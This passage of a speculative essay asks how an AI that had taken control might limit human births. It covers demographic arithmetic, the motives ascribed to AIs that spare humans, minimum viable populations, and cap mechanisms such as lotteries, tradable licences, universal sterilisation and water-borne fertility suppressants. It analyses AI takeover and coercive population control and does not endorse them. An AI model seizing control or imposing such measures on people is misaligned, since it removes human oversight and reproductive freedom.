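Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined housing costs, economic insecurity, government policy, social norms and smartphones, and concluded that none could account for such a large and widespread fall in birth rates. The fall has been steepest in poor and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women, which doesn't fit the idea that demanding careers are the main cause. They conjecture that modern life "makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap". An AI keeper could remove the expense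 of a third child, but it would make childlessness even easier, since nobody would need children for support in old age and the AI could supply endless entertainment and company.

Government payments and childcare seem to raise births somewhat. Between 1988 and 1997 the Canadian province of Quebec paid families up to 8,000 Canadian dollars after a birth, and Kevin Milligan (2005) estimated that this raised fertility by about a quarter among families entitled to the full sum. Part of such a rise can come from parents having the same number of children sooner. In Norway, Ronald Rindfuss and colleagues (2010) estimated that raising childcare places from none to enough for 60% of preschool children led women to have 0.5 to 0.7 more children each. Yet Norway now has places for nearly all preschool children, and its fertility rate is about 1.4 children per woman. South Korea has spent more than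 200 billion dollars to encourage births since 2006, but its rate fell from 1.13 that year to 0.72 in 2023.

Even the most favourable of these estimates would not produce rapid growth. Adding the Norwegian effect to a fertility rate of 1.5 gives between 2.0 and 2.2, about replacement level. Surveys in rich countries have long found that people want slightly more than two children on average and end up with fewer. If a keeper's help let everyone have exactly as many children as they wanted, and the average was 2.3, the population would grow by about 0.3% a year and double in around 230 years.

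No government has come close to removing the whole burden of raising a child, however, so these results may be a poor guide to what would happen under an AI that did. The number of children people want could also change once large families became easy and common.

Artificial wombs would make the average a poor guide. No artificial womb has yet carried a human baby from conception to birth. But if the AI supplied them, along with machines to raise the children, neither pregnancy nor exhaustion would limit family size. In Arenberg and colleagues' model, F would no longer have a ceiling. If one person in a million wanted 1,000 children, those 8,200 people would have 8.2 million children, fewer than are born worldwide in a month. If all those children wanted the same, they would have 8.2 billion children. The group would keep growing as long as more than one child in 1,000 shared the parent's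 wish.

Hardly anyone today seems to want as many children as possible. On the page *So aren’t humans “aligned” with natural selection after all?* in their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, and that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. They conclude that people want children, families and fun, and care little about spreading their genes. In their thought experiment, a treatment replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, which prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect that almost all parents would come to accept it once it had proved safe.

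Yudkowsky and Soares use human reproduction as an analogy for how an AI's goals might drift from its training, and they do not discuss population. If they are right about what people want, though, growth through artificial wombs would start from a very small number of people. The treatment in their analogy would also end the genetic selection that Collins and Page describe, because children without DNA can't inherit a gene for large families. Upbringing could still pass the preference on. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a handful of people may care deeply about spreading their genes, and that is enough for selection to act on if their children care too.

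This kind of growth would depend on equipment that the AI supplied. An AI worried about it could choose not to supply artificial wombs, which would leave people as free to have children as they are now.

### If people stopped dying of old age

Longer lives raise the population even if births stay the same. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares the effects of longer lives and higher fertility on population in 2050. The UN projects that Bulgaria will have 5.45 million people by then. It would have 5.88 million if Bulgarian women immediately began having children at the replacement rate, and 6.29 million if Bulgarians immediately began living as long as the Japanese do. In at least 28 countries and territories, longer lives would do more than replacement fertility to limit population decline by 2050.

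If nobody died at all, one might expect the population to grow without end, but it would not if each generation were smaller than the last. Suppose that every generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, which is what a fertility rate of 1.4 produces. If the first generation has G members, the total number of people who will ever live is

G × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + …) = 3G

so even with no deaths the population never exceeds three times the first generation. For today's world, the last 30 years brought about four billion births. If each later generation were two-thirds the size of the one before it, all future births would add up to twice that, or eight billion, and the population would approach 16 billion without reaching it.

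The ceiling rises steeply as fertility approaches replacement. If the first generation has G people and each later generation is q times the size of the one before, the ceiling is G ÷ (1 − q). At 1.9 children per woman, q is about 0.9 and the ceiling is more than ten times the first generation. At replacement there is no ceiling, but growth is still slow. Each generation adds the same number of people, about four billion every 30 years, so the yearly growth rate falls as the total rises. Growth compounds only when fertility is above replacement.

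Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010) reached a similar conclusion with real data in *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging*. They projected Sweden's 2005 population forward a century at that year's birth rates, under several assumptions about medicine. In the most radical case, where people did not age at all after 60, the population grew by only 22%, from 9.1 to 11.0 million. They called population changes in response to dramatic life extension "surprisingly small and slow" (quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Reminder That Overpopulation Will Never Be an Issue*).

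Foundations that promote research on ending ageing sponsored the study, but its arithmetic is easy to follow. Swedish women in 2005 had fewer than 1.8 children each, and a person who stops ageing at 60 still has a 60-year-old's risk of dying every year. A country with four children per woman would have grown enormously even without longer lives. The result also depends on the century-long horizon, because most of the people the treatment saved would still have been alive at the end of it.

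All these calculations assume that women stop having children by about 50, as they do now. A keeper able to stop ageing could probably also preserve fertility, and people who expected to live for thousands of years might start a new family now and then. If every couple had one child per century indefinitely, there would be 0.005 births per person each year. With almost no deaths, the population would grow by about 0.5% a year and double every 140 years. At 10 kilowatts per person, it would use a billionth of the Sun's output after about 1,700 years. Yet only one couple in ten would have a baby in any given decade, which would look like extremely low fertility.

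## Which reasons for keeping humans would lead to a small fixed population?

An AI's rule on births would depend on why it kept people. An AI that cared only that the species still existed could cap births, while one that cared whether people got what they wanted could allow them, even if both spent the same tiny share of their resources on humans. Researchers have suggested several motives for sparing humans, mostly without asking how each would affect births.

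### Reluctance to kill

An AI might spare people only because it was unwilling to kill anyone. It would then have no reason to allow births, since preventing a birth kills nobody. It could make everyone alive the last generation by sterilising them painlessly and treating them well for the rest of their lives, and it would have the Earth to itself after about 120 years.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a list based on the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, includes a gentler version in which AIs replace humans but give them "a graceful exit". People come to see the AIs as their worthy descendants, much as parents take pride in a child who surpasses them. If people felt that way, births might dwindle without a ban.

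Many humans care how animals are treated but not whether their species survives. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a 2023 post by Soares, loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of their own resources to end it. The commenter likes chickens and wishes them well, but wouldn't mind a future without them. An AI that felt this way about humans could be kind to everyone alive and not mind if humans died out.

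The estimates by Greenblatt at Redwood Research would reflect prevented births only if they led to human extinction within 300 years. A cap that shrank the population to 10 million through fewer births would not change his figures. One reader of his notes therefore distinguished two kinds of doom. In one, everyone dies suddenly within the next century. In the other, vastly fewer people are born and thrive over at least the next 500 years than otherwise would have. The reader thought the second was much more likely.

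If the AI ended ageing, humanity could survive by Greenblatt's definition even if no more children were born. Suppose everyone had the yearly risk of death of a ten-year-old in a rich country today, about 1 in 10,000. After 300 years 97% of people would still be alive, and it would take about 6,900 years for half of them to die.

Greenblatt's definition of death could matter too, because it includes changing people without their informed consent into extremely different people, for instance by giving them wildly different preferences. An AI that rewired people's brains until they no longer wanted children might therefore count as killing them, whereas one that sterilised them probably would not. Greenblatt doesn't discuss either case.

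### Wanting humans to exist

An AI that wanted the human species to exist would have to allow some births, unless it stopped people from dying. The number of births it allowed would depend on whether it valued a large population more than a small one. If 10,000 people satisfied it as fully as 10 billion, it would have no reason of its own to let the population grow.

Zoos are the closest human example of keeping a small, fixed population to preserve a species. Breeding programmes for endangered animals usually aim to keep 90% of the founders' genetic diversity for 100 years. A coordinator recommends which animals should breed, and zoos separate the others or give them contraceptives because space is limited. The staff may love the animals, but keeping tigers in existence doesn't require more tigers every year.

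An AI that cared only about not losing the species for good might not need any living people. It could store everyone's genomes and make new humans whenever it had a use for them. At two bits per letter, both copies of one person's genome take up about 1.5 gigabytes. The genomes of everyone alive would take up about 13 exabytes, a small fraction of the hard-drive capacity that factories produce in a year.

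An AI that owned the solar system would not face a zoo's limits on space and money. Cutting the population from 8.2 billion to 10,000 would save it only about 2 parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output. In the Redwood Research discussion, Greenblatt estimated that giving humans an entire star after the first few decades would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of all galactic resources. He assumed a patient AI that didn't especially want resources close to the Earth. With 4 billion reachable galaxies of 100 billion stars each, one star is 1 part in 4 × 10²⁰, so his estimate is about right.

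The number of people matters more at the start, when the AI has to rescue them. Greenblatt described a quick way to do this if the AI was going to ruin the Earth. It would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then finish expanding. Moving 10,000 people would presumably be much faster than moving 8 billion. He guessed that a delay of up to three years would lose the AI about a billionth of its resources. At that rate, a month's delay would lose it a tenth of a galaxy, or about ten billion stars. An AI that cared about the number of stars it lost, rather than the fraction of its resources, might save only 10,000 people and let everyone else die.

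The burden of saving people could therefore explain why only a few survived, but not why the AI would stop them from multiplying afterwards. Saving them would no longer delay the AI once they were in shelters, and one star could supply 10,000 people and their descendants through more than 4,000 years of growth at 1% a year. To keep the population small throughout that time, the AI would need another reason, such as indifference to how many people there are or fear of what a larger number might do.

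Indifference to the number of humans wouldn't by itself lead an AI to cap the population. Such an AI would be as content with a billion people as with 10,000, so a slight additional motive would decide whether it imposed a cap. It might hold the population down if it found humans a nuisance to manage, but if it cared a little about would-be parents, it would let them have children.

Concern for other animals could also lead an AI to cap the human population. A reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that an AI might care about humans no more than about whales or chimpanzees. It might then limit the number of people on Earth for the sake of other species, as people cull deer to protect forests. Greenblatt replied that it seemed natural for an AI to care more about human preferences than those of other creatures. Even if he is wrong, this motive would limit births only where humans competed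 with wildlife, and the AI could offer people room in space.

### Humans as caretakers

The essay by A. Nobody gives the most direct argument for a small population. In it, the AI keeps humans as an emergency repair crew, because a severe solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse or a system-wide malfunction could disable its machines, including its repair robots, but might leave human brains unharmed. Humans can improvise in unfamiliar situations, and people who depended on the AI for food and comfort would want to get it working again.

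A crew needs only enough members to do the job, and A. Nobody gives several reasons to keep it as small as possible. Each extra person would use resources, and a large population would be harder to manage and more likely to produce sabotage or organised resistance. A small one would be easier to watch, and the AI could shape its culture in detail until people reacted predictably in an emergency. A. Nobody also expects the AI to keep these people happy, since contented people have less reason to rebel.

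Keeping the population small would save negligible resources, so the argument for it rests on control. The evidence that control requires a small population is thin. A. Nobody's examples of societies that became obedient through surveillance and social engineering are East Germany, which had about 16 million people, and North Korea, which has about 26 million. If anything, these examples show that a government far less capable than a superintelligence can control tens of millions of people.

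Fear of revolt would lead an AI to keep a small population only if that fear fell within a narrow range. If every person had the same small chance of starting a successful revolt, cutting the population from 8.2 billion to 10,000 would make a revolt about 800,000 times less likely. But an AI that could reliably prevent revolts would gain almost nothing from that, and an AI that tolerated no risk would keep nobody. A. Nobody concedes the second point, writing that the AI might treat even a negligible threat as intolerable. The AI would have to be worried enough to remove nearly everyone, yet still trust the rest to repair it.

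The value of a spare crew is also a reason to keep more than one small group. If a disaster had a 10% chance of wiping out each settlement, independently of the others, the chance of losing everyone would be 10% with one settlement and 1 in 100,000 with five. A reader who replied to the essay proposed a similar arrangement of scattered groups with different degrees of autonomy, and A. Nobody agreed that a superintelligent AI would probably consider such arrangements. The AI could still cap the total population, but the cap would be larger than the minimum for one crew.

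The same reader raised two objections to having human caretakers at all. Sealed, highly redundant machines might be more reliable than a society of people over thousands of years. And if the AI made people fully obedient, they might lose the ability to improvise, which was the reason for keeping them.

A. Nobody sees births as the weak point of the plan. The wish to have children is strong and might survive any amount of conditioning, so a ban could cause lasting resentment. The AI would then have to accept that risk or phase out natural reproduction, perhaps by making all children artificially. A larger population free to have children might be safer for the AI than a small, resentful one, but A. Nobody doesn't consider that option.

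After listing the advantages of human caretakers, A. Nobody concedes that the AI wouldn't truly need them and could almost certainly design systems to do the same work. In the conclusion, A. Nobody doesn't accept the essay's premise, expects extinction instead, and calls the essay highly speculative and below their usual standard. The essay is still a useful account of how an AI that needed humans as tools might think about their number, but it isn't a forecast.

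### Respect for what people want

Christiano's kind of keeper would produce the opposite rule. In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argued that humans care, at least a little, about the preferences of the creatures they meet, even powerless ones. People care slightly about whether actual cows get what they want, as well as enjoying the sight of cows, which a well-designed model could also provide. An AI that cared about humans in this way would count a couple's wish for a child in favour of the birth.

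Soares summarised the reasoning behind Christiano's hopes. Humans are the only advanced minds known, and they have some of this concern, so one might start with a 50% chance that another mind would have it too. Arguments that human kindness depended on accidents of evolution might lower that to 10%, but hardly to 0.1%, especially if the concern only has to be very weak. Soares was sceptical, partly because there are many ways to satisfy a creature's preferences and most might not turn out well for the creature.

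Christiano's example of cows is less reassuring about births than about survival. Farmers decide when nearly every dairy cow gets pregnant and usually take the calf away soon after birth. Even humans who care about animals rarely give them anything like reproductive freedom. Animal charities, for example, encourage people to neuter their cats and dogs because unwanted kittens and puppies often suffer.

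The difference may be that animals can't explain what they want or plan for their young. Christiano compared humans under an AI to a weaker species whose members have preferences about as coherent as ours and can discuss their future with each other. He thought most people who wanted to help such creatures would ask them, and would try something else if they disliked the help. An AI that asked people about a cap on births would soon learn that many objected.

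Another commenter suggested that a helper afraid of getting someone's preferences wrong could simply leave them alone. For humans, this could mean a fixed allotment of energy, matter or territory to use as they choose. Christiano imagined the weaker species hoping for a trillionth of the universe's resources. A trillionth of the stars in the table of energy use would be about 400 million stars. People with that much would eventually have to limit their numbers, but they could decide when and how.

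Much depends on whose preferences the AI counts. Christiano meant the preferences of weak agents that already exist. If the AI kept applying this principle, each child's preferences would count as much as its parents' once it was born. If the AI cared only about people who were alive at the takeover, those people could have children because they wanted them, and perhaps grandchildren because they cared about them too. After they had all died, nobody's wish for a child would count.

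A commenter also objected that the AI might not favour existing minds at all. They expected that on reflection they would care about all the minds that could exist, not just the ones that happened to be alive in 2022. An AI with that view would choose the minds it found most worthwhile, and if it wanted something humanlike, the commenter thought it would model them on an exaggerated human ideal. It might create enormous numbers of these beings while allowing ordinary people no children. Christiano replied that he didn't think humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures given enough time to reflect.

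### Keeping humans for a buyer

An AI that had no use for humans might keep them because someone else would offer it something in return. When a reader asked Greenblatt how much of his optimism came from such trades and how much from the AI itself caring, he said perhaps 60% trade and 40% care, though he wasn't sure. The sceptical reader who put the overall chance that an AI would care at 10 to 15% at most also gave trade most of the weight, with 1% on preferences from training, 1% on deals with humans in other branches of reality where alignment had succeeded, and 5 to 10% on aliens.

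If these proportions are right, the rule on births would usually depend on what the buyers wanted. In the Redwood Research discussion, one commenter expected buyers to want different things. Some might pay extra for a humanity that had its own star system and had never suffered serious harm. Others might prefer a pristine copy in stasis to people whose culture had developed for millions of years under poor conditions. Collectors might want humans only as curiosities. A buyer who wanted the original species in its original state would have a reason to oppose births, because a population changes with every generation.

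The same commenter thought uncertainty would favour storing people digitally. At the time of the takeover, the AI might not know whether aliens existed or what they would pay for. Digital copies of everyone's brains would suit the widest range of customers, since the AI could rebuild the solar system later for the few who wanted people living in it. The AI could leave the copies switched off until someone asked for them. Nobody would have children during that time, which might last billions of years.

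Greenblatt found it more plausible that somebody would pay for humans to be treated as they would want. He would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans nearly as bad as killing them. Keeping humans physically alive would take only slightly more of the AI's resources than storing them. He later estimated a 75% chance that trade would give an AI enough reason to keep people alive, provided the AI cared about such trades and no one offered more for something else.

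Even generous aliens who bargained for human survival might not ask whether people could have children. The sceptical reader argued that the aliens' kindness would have to include sadness that humans in particular didn't exist, even if a trillion other happy beings lived elsewhere. Aliens like that might be satisfied with a small, healthy population. To secure reproductive freedom for humans, they would also have to care about people's choices and say so in the bargain. Greenblatt and the commenter both treat the bargain as one for living people, and neither discusses whether it would cover people who might be born later.

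### Would the AI's other aims distort its kindness?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a weak preference for humans would stay in a recognisable form. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that an AI's other preferences would interact with any small wish to preserve people and distort it. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, compares this to how people conserve animals. They campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out in obscurity. An AI might likewise preserve the parts of humanity it found appealing and, perhaps, make a new breed of humans without music or loneliness.

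This objection applies more to births than to survival. Humanity is easiest to change before the next generation exists. An AI that hesitated to alter living people, who would object, could design their children instead. It might allow plenty of births and still decide who had children, with whom, and which genes the children inherited. Greenblatt's broad definition of death would cover adults the AI had turned into different people, but not children it had designed before birth.

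Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and therefore repeats the same best day forever. An AI might similarly value everything people value about their lives except the arrival of new people. It might keep everyone healthy and happy for thousands of years and not regard the absence of births as a loss. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider their own example plausible, because engineers who could come that close to giving an AI human values would probably notice the gap and fix it before the AI acted.

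Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's other examples, which they offer as illustrations rather than predictions, would restrict births as a side effect. An AI that wanted to grant people's wishes might first separate them so that they couldn't kill each other. They could then have no ordinary families, though some might wish for a child. If the AI counted every animal as a person, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals, in which the number of humans hardly mattered. Or it might upload everyone and leave them alone, and the first person to master the digital environment might then rule the rest permanently and decide who could reproduce.

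Greenblatt replies that he expects much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from a wish to fulfil their preferences in an undistorted form. A rule against uploading people who regard it as death seems natural to him, and following it would take few additional resources. One critic doubted that a superintelligence would reserve a fixed share of its wealth for such a wish, regardless of what else those resources could do. To the critic, this looked like a human quirk that would handicap a very capable mind. Greenblatt answered that an AI's preferences might not be proportional to resources, and could be very inhuman.

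The disagreement is more about what the AI would want for humans than how strongly it would want it. An AI that spent a billionth of its resources on fulfilling people's wishes would go thousands of years without a reason to cap births. If it spent the same share on keeping humans the way it preferred them, it could cap births from the first day or breed people to its own taste. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and among people who care about animals, some have the first attitude and others have the second.

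### How small could the population be?

Even an AI that wanted to keep as few people as possible would need enough for the population to survive. Ecologists use the term "minimum viable population" for the smallest population likely to survive for a given time. A very small group could die out by chance, for example after a few bad years or a run of baby boys. The AI could prevent most such accidents, but a small population would still lose genetic diversity.

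Geneticists measure this diversity by the chance that two copies of a gene, picked at random from the population, differ. Every person has two copies of most genes, so a group of N people carries 2N copies. Two copies in the next generation come from the same copy in this one with probability 1/(2N), and are then identical unless one has mutated. Real populations lose diversity faster than this, because some people have no children and others have many. The effective population size, written Ne, is the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity as fast as the real one. After t generations, the share of diversity remaining is

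(1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

The table applies this formula with 30-year generations and no new mutations.

| Effective size | After 300 years | After 3,000 years | After 30,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 37% | almost none |
| 500 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A population that has to last ten times as long must be ten times as large to keep the same share of its genetic diversity. Keeping 90% for t generations takes an effective size of about 4.75 × t. Zoos aim to keep 90% for 100 years, which is little more than three human generations, so an effective size of 16 would meet their standard for humans. Keeping 90% for 10,000 years would take about 1,600.

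The best-known rule of thumb comes from the Australian geneticist Ian Franklin, who proposed in 1980 that an effective size of 50 was enough to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 was enough to keep a population able to evolve. Inbreeding makes children more likely to inherit the same harmful gene variant from both parents. Franklin chose 50 because animal breeders had found that their stock could tolerate an increase in inbreeding of about 1% per generation, which is the rate at an effective size of 50, or 1/(2 × 50).

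His figure of 500 balances loss against mutation. Suppose a trait has genetic variation V. Each generation the population loses V/(2Ne) of it by chance and gains a little, m, from new mutations. The two are equal when

V = 2 × Ne × m

Experiments on fruit fly bristles suggested that m, the genetic variation that mutation adds each generation, was about a thousandth of the variation that comes from the environment. With an effective population size (Ne) of 500, genetic variation then settles at the same level as environmental variation, which is typical of many traits. The estimate depends heavily on those flies, and a smaller m would require a larger population.

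Richard Frankham, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook argued in 2014 that both numbers were too low. They recommended at least 100 to limit the loss of fitness to 10% over five generations, and at least 1,000 to keep the ability to evolve. Franklin and two colleagues replied that the original rule was still valid.

These are effective sizes, and the head count would normally be larger. For humans, it's often around three times as large, since it includes children and older people. A keeper could narrow the gap by controlling births. In a population of constant size, the effective size is approximately

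4N / (v + 2)

where N is the number of parents and v is the variance in how many children they have. If family sizes vary at random around an average of two, v is 2 and the effective size equals N. If everyone has exactly two children, v is 0 and the effective size is 2N. An AI that wanted the smallest healthy population would therefore have a genetic reason to give every couple the same number of children, as well as a reason to cap the total.

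Researchers who study long space voyages have faced a similar problem, and their answers differ widely. In 2002 the anthropologist John Moore estimated that about 160 people could sustain a 200-year voyage, or perhaps 80 if they followed strict rules about when to have children. Cameron Smith, another anthropologist, rejected such low numbers in 2014. He calculated that a healthy population on a 150-year voyage would need 14,000 to 44,000 people, and he recommended 40,000. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that a starting crew of 98 was enough.

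Smith wanted the travellers to arrive with most of their genetic diversity intact. Marin and Beluffi required much less. Their crew had to survive without close relatives having children together, under rules that regulated births throughout the simulated voyage. The crews could grow to several hundred, but even an effective size of 250 would keep only two-thirds of the original diversity over about 210 generations. All three researchers assumed that the ship couldn't get new genes from elsewhere.

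A keeper could preserve genetic diversity in frozen embryos, eggs or sperm instead of a large living population. In July 2025 an American couple had a baby from an embryo frozen since 1994, and colder or better-protected storage might last far longer. A random sample of 50 unrelated people contains 99% of a large population's diversity, because taking the sample loses only as much diversity as one generation of breeding at that population size. Rare variants are harder to capture. If 1 in 10,000 copies of a gene carries a particular variant, a sample of 500 people has only about a 10% chance of including it. A keeper with eggs, sperm or complete genomes from everyone alive today could avoid that loss, and could reintroduce variants that the living population had lost.

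With such a store, the genetic minimum could fall to a few dozen people, or even to none for a while. The larger estimates apply only to people who must reproduce without outside help. Caretakers might have to, since the AI would be keeping them for a disaster in which its own laboratories might not work.

### Losing skills and languages

A small population can lose knowledge as well as genes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of this in 2004 to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians, who numbered a few thousand, apparently had fewer kinds of tools than their ancestors had before rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners happen to do better, and a larger group has more chances to produce one of them. The average skill changes in each generation by

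−a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, a is how much skill a typical copy loses, and b is how much the learners' results vary. Skill holds steady when this is zero. If a is 7 times b, that takes about 600 people, and if a is 10 times b it takes about 12,000. Under these assumptions, a moderately harder skill needs a much larger group. Other archaeologists dispute the Tasmanian evidence, and in 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that population size doesn't explain past changes in the complexity of human tools.

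An AI could store recordings and teach any skill on request, which would remove most of this problem while the AI was working, but caretakers would need the skills when it wasn't. Estimates of how many people a technical society requires differ even more than the genetic estimates. Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 settlers could do enough work to survive on Mars. The science fiction writer Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that keeping today's technology going might take 100 million people, because it depends on so many specialised trades. Repairing a superintelligent AI's equipment would probably take more specialists than Salotti's settlement would have, so an AI that seriously relied on humans might not want a small population.

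Languages depend on children growing up speaking them. The world has about 7,000 languages, and roughly half have fewer than 10,000 speakers. If a language needs a community of 500 to stay in everyday use, a population of 10,000 could keep 20 languages in use. The AI could record the rest, but no one would grow up speaking them unless it allowed more births.

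## How could an AI hold a population at a fixed number?

To keep the population constant, an AI would have to limit births each year to the population divided by the average lifespan in years. If nearly everyone survived childhood, the share of people under 18 would be about 18 divided by that lifespan.

| Population | Average lifespan | Births per year | Share under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 80 years | 100 million | 22.5% |
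| 8 billion | 1,000 years | 8 million | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 80 years | 125 | 22.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 years | 10 | 1.8% |

In every row of the table, women have children at about the replacement rate. A cap at today's population would therefore allow about two children per woman in the long run, which is more than women now have in over half of all countries. Under such a cap, most people in Japan or Italy could have as many children as they do now.

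The first decades would be much harder, because today's population is young and growing. The UN estimates that about 132 million people were born in 2024 and about 62 million died. An AI that froze the population immediately would have to cut births by more than half, to about one child per woman, and could raise the limit only as today's large young generations grew old and died. It could instead allow two children per woman from the start, let the population keep growing for several decades, and set the cap at the size it reached when growth stopped.

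A cap for each country would also be harsher than one for the whole world. Japan's deaths already outnumber its births by more than two to one, so a Japanese cap would restrict nobody, while African countries with young populations would have to cut births drastically. Under a single world cap, the births Japan didn't use could happen elsewhere.

### Shrinking populations and longer lives

A cap is more severe if the population has to fall to reach it. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines an AI designed to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, which confines them to something like a zoo and uses the rest of the Earth for other purposes. The billion is a minimum, but an AI that wanted the space would have no reason to keep more people. A rule of one child per couple roughly halves each generation, so it would take three or four generations to bring today's population down to a billion,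 and about 20 generations, or 600 years, to bring it down to 10,000. An AI could reach 10,000 within about a century by allowing only 125 births a year from the start, about one for every million births today.

Longer lives would have a similar effect even if the population stayed at 8 billion. If medicine cut deaths to one person in a thousand each year, the cap would allow only 8 million births a year. The world has about two billion women between 15 and 49, so at that rate they would have about one child for every seven women. Later generations would be small enough for each woman to have two children again, so the people alive when the treatment arrived would bear almost the whole loss.

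The AI could spread the loss more evenly by also extending fertility. Four billion couples could then have two children each over the next thousand years, at 8 million births a year. Nobody would have to remain childless, but the average wait for a child would be about 500 years.

### Who gets to have the children?

A cap determines how many children people can have in total but not which people have them. The simplest rule gives everyone the same quota. The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought it reasonable to give each person one birthright, so that a couple could have two children without buying more rights. Couples would decide for themselves whether to use their rights, and only people who wanted large families would be worse off.

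An equal quota doesn't keep a population constant, because not everyone uses all of it. Suppose 15% of women have no children, 20% have one and 65% have the two they are allowed. The average is 1.5, and the population shrinks by more than a quarter each generation. To reach the replacement rate of about 2.1, the women in the largest group would need to average almost three children. An AI that wanted a constant number would have to let people transfer unused births to others, or keep adjusting the quota.

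It could instead allow one birth for each death. In a population of 10,000 with 80-year lives, a place would open about every three days and go to the next couple in a queue. This would hold the population at 10,000, but an epidemic that killed 1,000 people in one year would lead to 1,000 births soon afterwards. Most of the people born then would reach old age together, and their deaths would cause another wave of births.

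The rule would also give prospective parents a reason to want somebody dead. Kurt Vonnegut's short story *2 B R 0 2 B* (1962) is set in a United States that has cured ageing and fixed its population at 40 million. A newborn may live only if someone volunteers to die. The father of triplets has found only one volunteer, his children's grandfather, so he shoots two officials and then himself to make room for all three. An AI that watched people closely could prevent murders, but it might not prevent families from pressuring elderly relatives to volunteer.

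The AI could use a lottery to decide who had children. If couples could win any number of times and won twice on average, about 14% would never win and 32% would win three times or more. The AI could avoid this by letting nobody win again until everyone who wanted a child had one, but the lottery would then decide only the order in which couples had children. If very few births were allowed, as in a rapid reduction to 10,000 people, almost everyone would lose. A lottery would also give the same odds to a couple who desperately wanted a child and a couple who would only quite like one.

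An AI that kept humans as workers might prefer to use births as a reward. According to A. Nobody, it could permit births in return for loyal service or exceptional achievement, and raise people in a culture that treated having a child as an honour rather than a right. This would give the AI influence over everyone who hoped for a child, but A. Nobody also expects the people it refused to become bitter and the rest to envy one another. A reader argued in the comments that a limited but meaningful way to have children might still be more stable than suppressing the wish altogether.

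An AI might not notice that people resent its limits on having children. In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, a well-meaning AI gives people a high standard of living. Some groups want as many children as they like and resent its population control, but they keep quiet because they know challenging it would be suicidal. This scenario is imaginary, but an AI that ruled by fear would have trouble learning whether people accepted its limits, unless it could read their thoughts.

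### Licences that people can trade

Economists have proposed combining equal quotas with a market. In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964), Kenneth Boulding suggested giving each young woman certificates for about 2.2 children, divided into units of a tenth of a child. She would need ten units for each child and could buy, sell, inherit or give them away. The government would fix the total number of units, and their price would rise or fall until people wanted as many births as the total allowed. A woman who wanted four children would have to buy the extra units, and one who wanted none could sell all of hers.

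Tradable birth allowances benefit the rich when they are cheap and the poor when they are expensive enough, according to de la Croix and Gosseries (2009) in *Population Policy Through Tradable Procreation Entitlements*. A likely reason is that poorer families tend to have more children. When allowances are cheap, poorer families buy spare ones from richer families, but when the price is high enough, they gain more by having fewer children and selling their allowances. De la Croix and Gosseries conclude that such a scheme could control population efficiently without necessarily taking from the poor. They also find that population control raises the average education of the next generation, while policies to encourage births lower it.

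Their conclusions are about human economies. If an AI supplied every comfort, money might buy nothing that people lacked, and few would give up the chance to have a child for it. They might trade licences for whatever remained scarce, such as a house in a particular place or another person's labour, and people who had none of these would go without children.

The market would also fail to hold the population steady if people wanted too few children. If women wanted 1.5 children on average and had licences for 2.1, hardly anyone would need to buy one, the price would fall to almost nothing, and the population would shrink. De la Croix and Gosseries also consider tradable exemptions from having children as a remedy for underpopulation. An AI trying to hold an exact number might need both licences and exemptions, and would then restrict the freedom not to have children as well as the freedom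 to have them.

### Making infertility the default

Under any of these rules, some people would conceive without permission. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that guarding every person would take few resources, so the AI could easily detect these pregnancies. Deciding what to do about them would be harder. Human governments have used fines, sterilisation and abortion, and an AI reluctant to harm people might find all of these unacceptable.

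An AI could make everyone infertile and reverse the treatment only for people it allowed to have children. Bernard Berelson's *Beyond Family Planning* (1969) describes a similar proposal by the physicist William Shockley. Doctors would give every girl a long-lasting contraceptive implant, remove it only if she held a government certificate, and replace it after each birth. The public would vote on how fast the population should grow, and women could sell their certificates.

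Berelson also describes the physiologist Melvin Ketchel's proposal that a government add a mild fertility-reducing substance to the water supply and adjust the dose until births reached the level it wanted. Nobody would need permission, and the government wouldn't choose who had children. Couples who already had difficulty conceiving would lose the most, while very fertile ones might hardly notice. No such substance existed, but inventing one would probably be easy for a superintelligence.

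Default infertility would reduce births even if the AI granted every request. Jonathan Bearak and colleagues (2020) estimated that nearly half of the world's pregnancies between 2015 and 2019 were unintended. Most of these ended in abortion, but the rest led to tens of millions of births a year that nobody would have requested. An AI that wanted fewer people and preferred not to refuse anyone might find default infertility enough.

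If the AI failed, people could no longer reproduce. If a disaster disabled it for 40 years, most women would pass the age of childbearing before anybody could reverse the treatment. This would be a particular problem for the caretakers A. Nobody imagines, because the AI keeps them for such a disaster. A treatment that wore off after a few years without renewal would solve this, but people could then regain their fertility by escaping or disabling the AI's machines.

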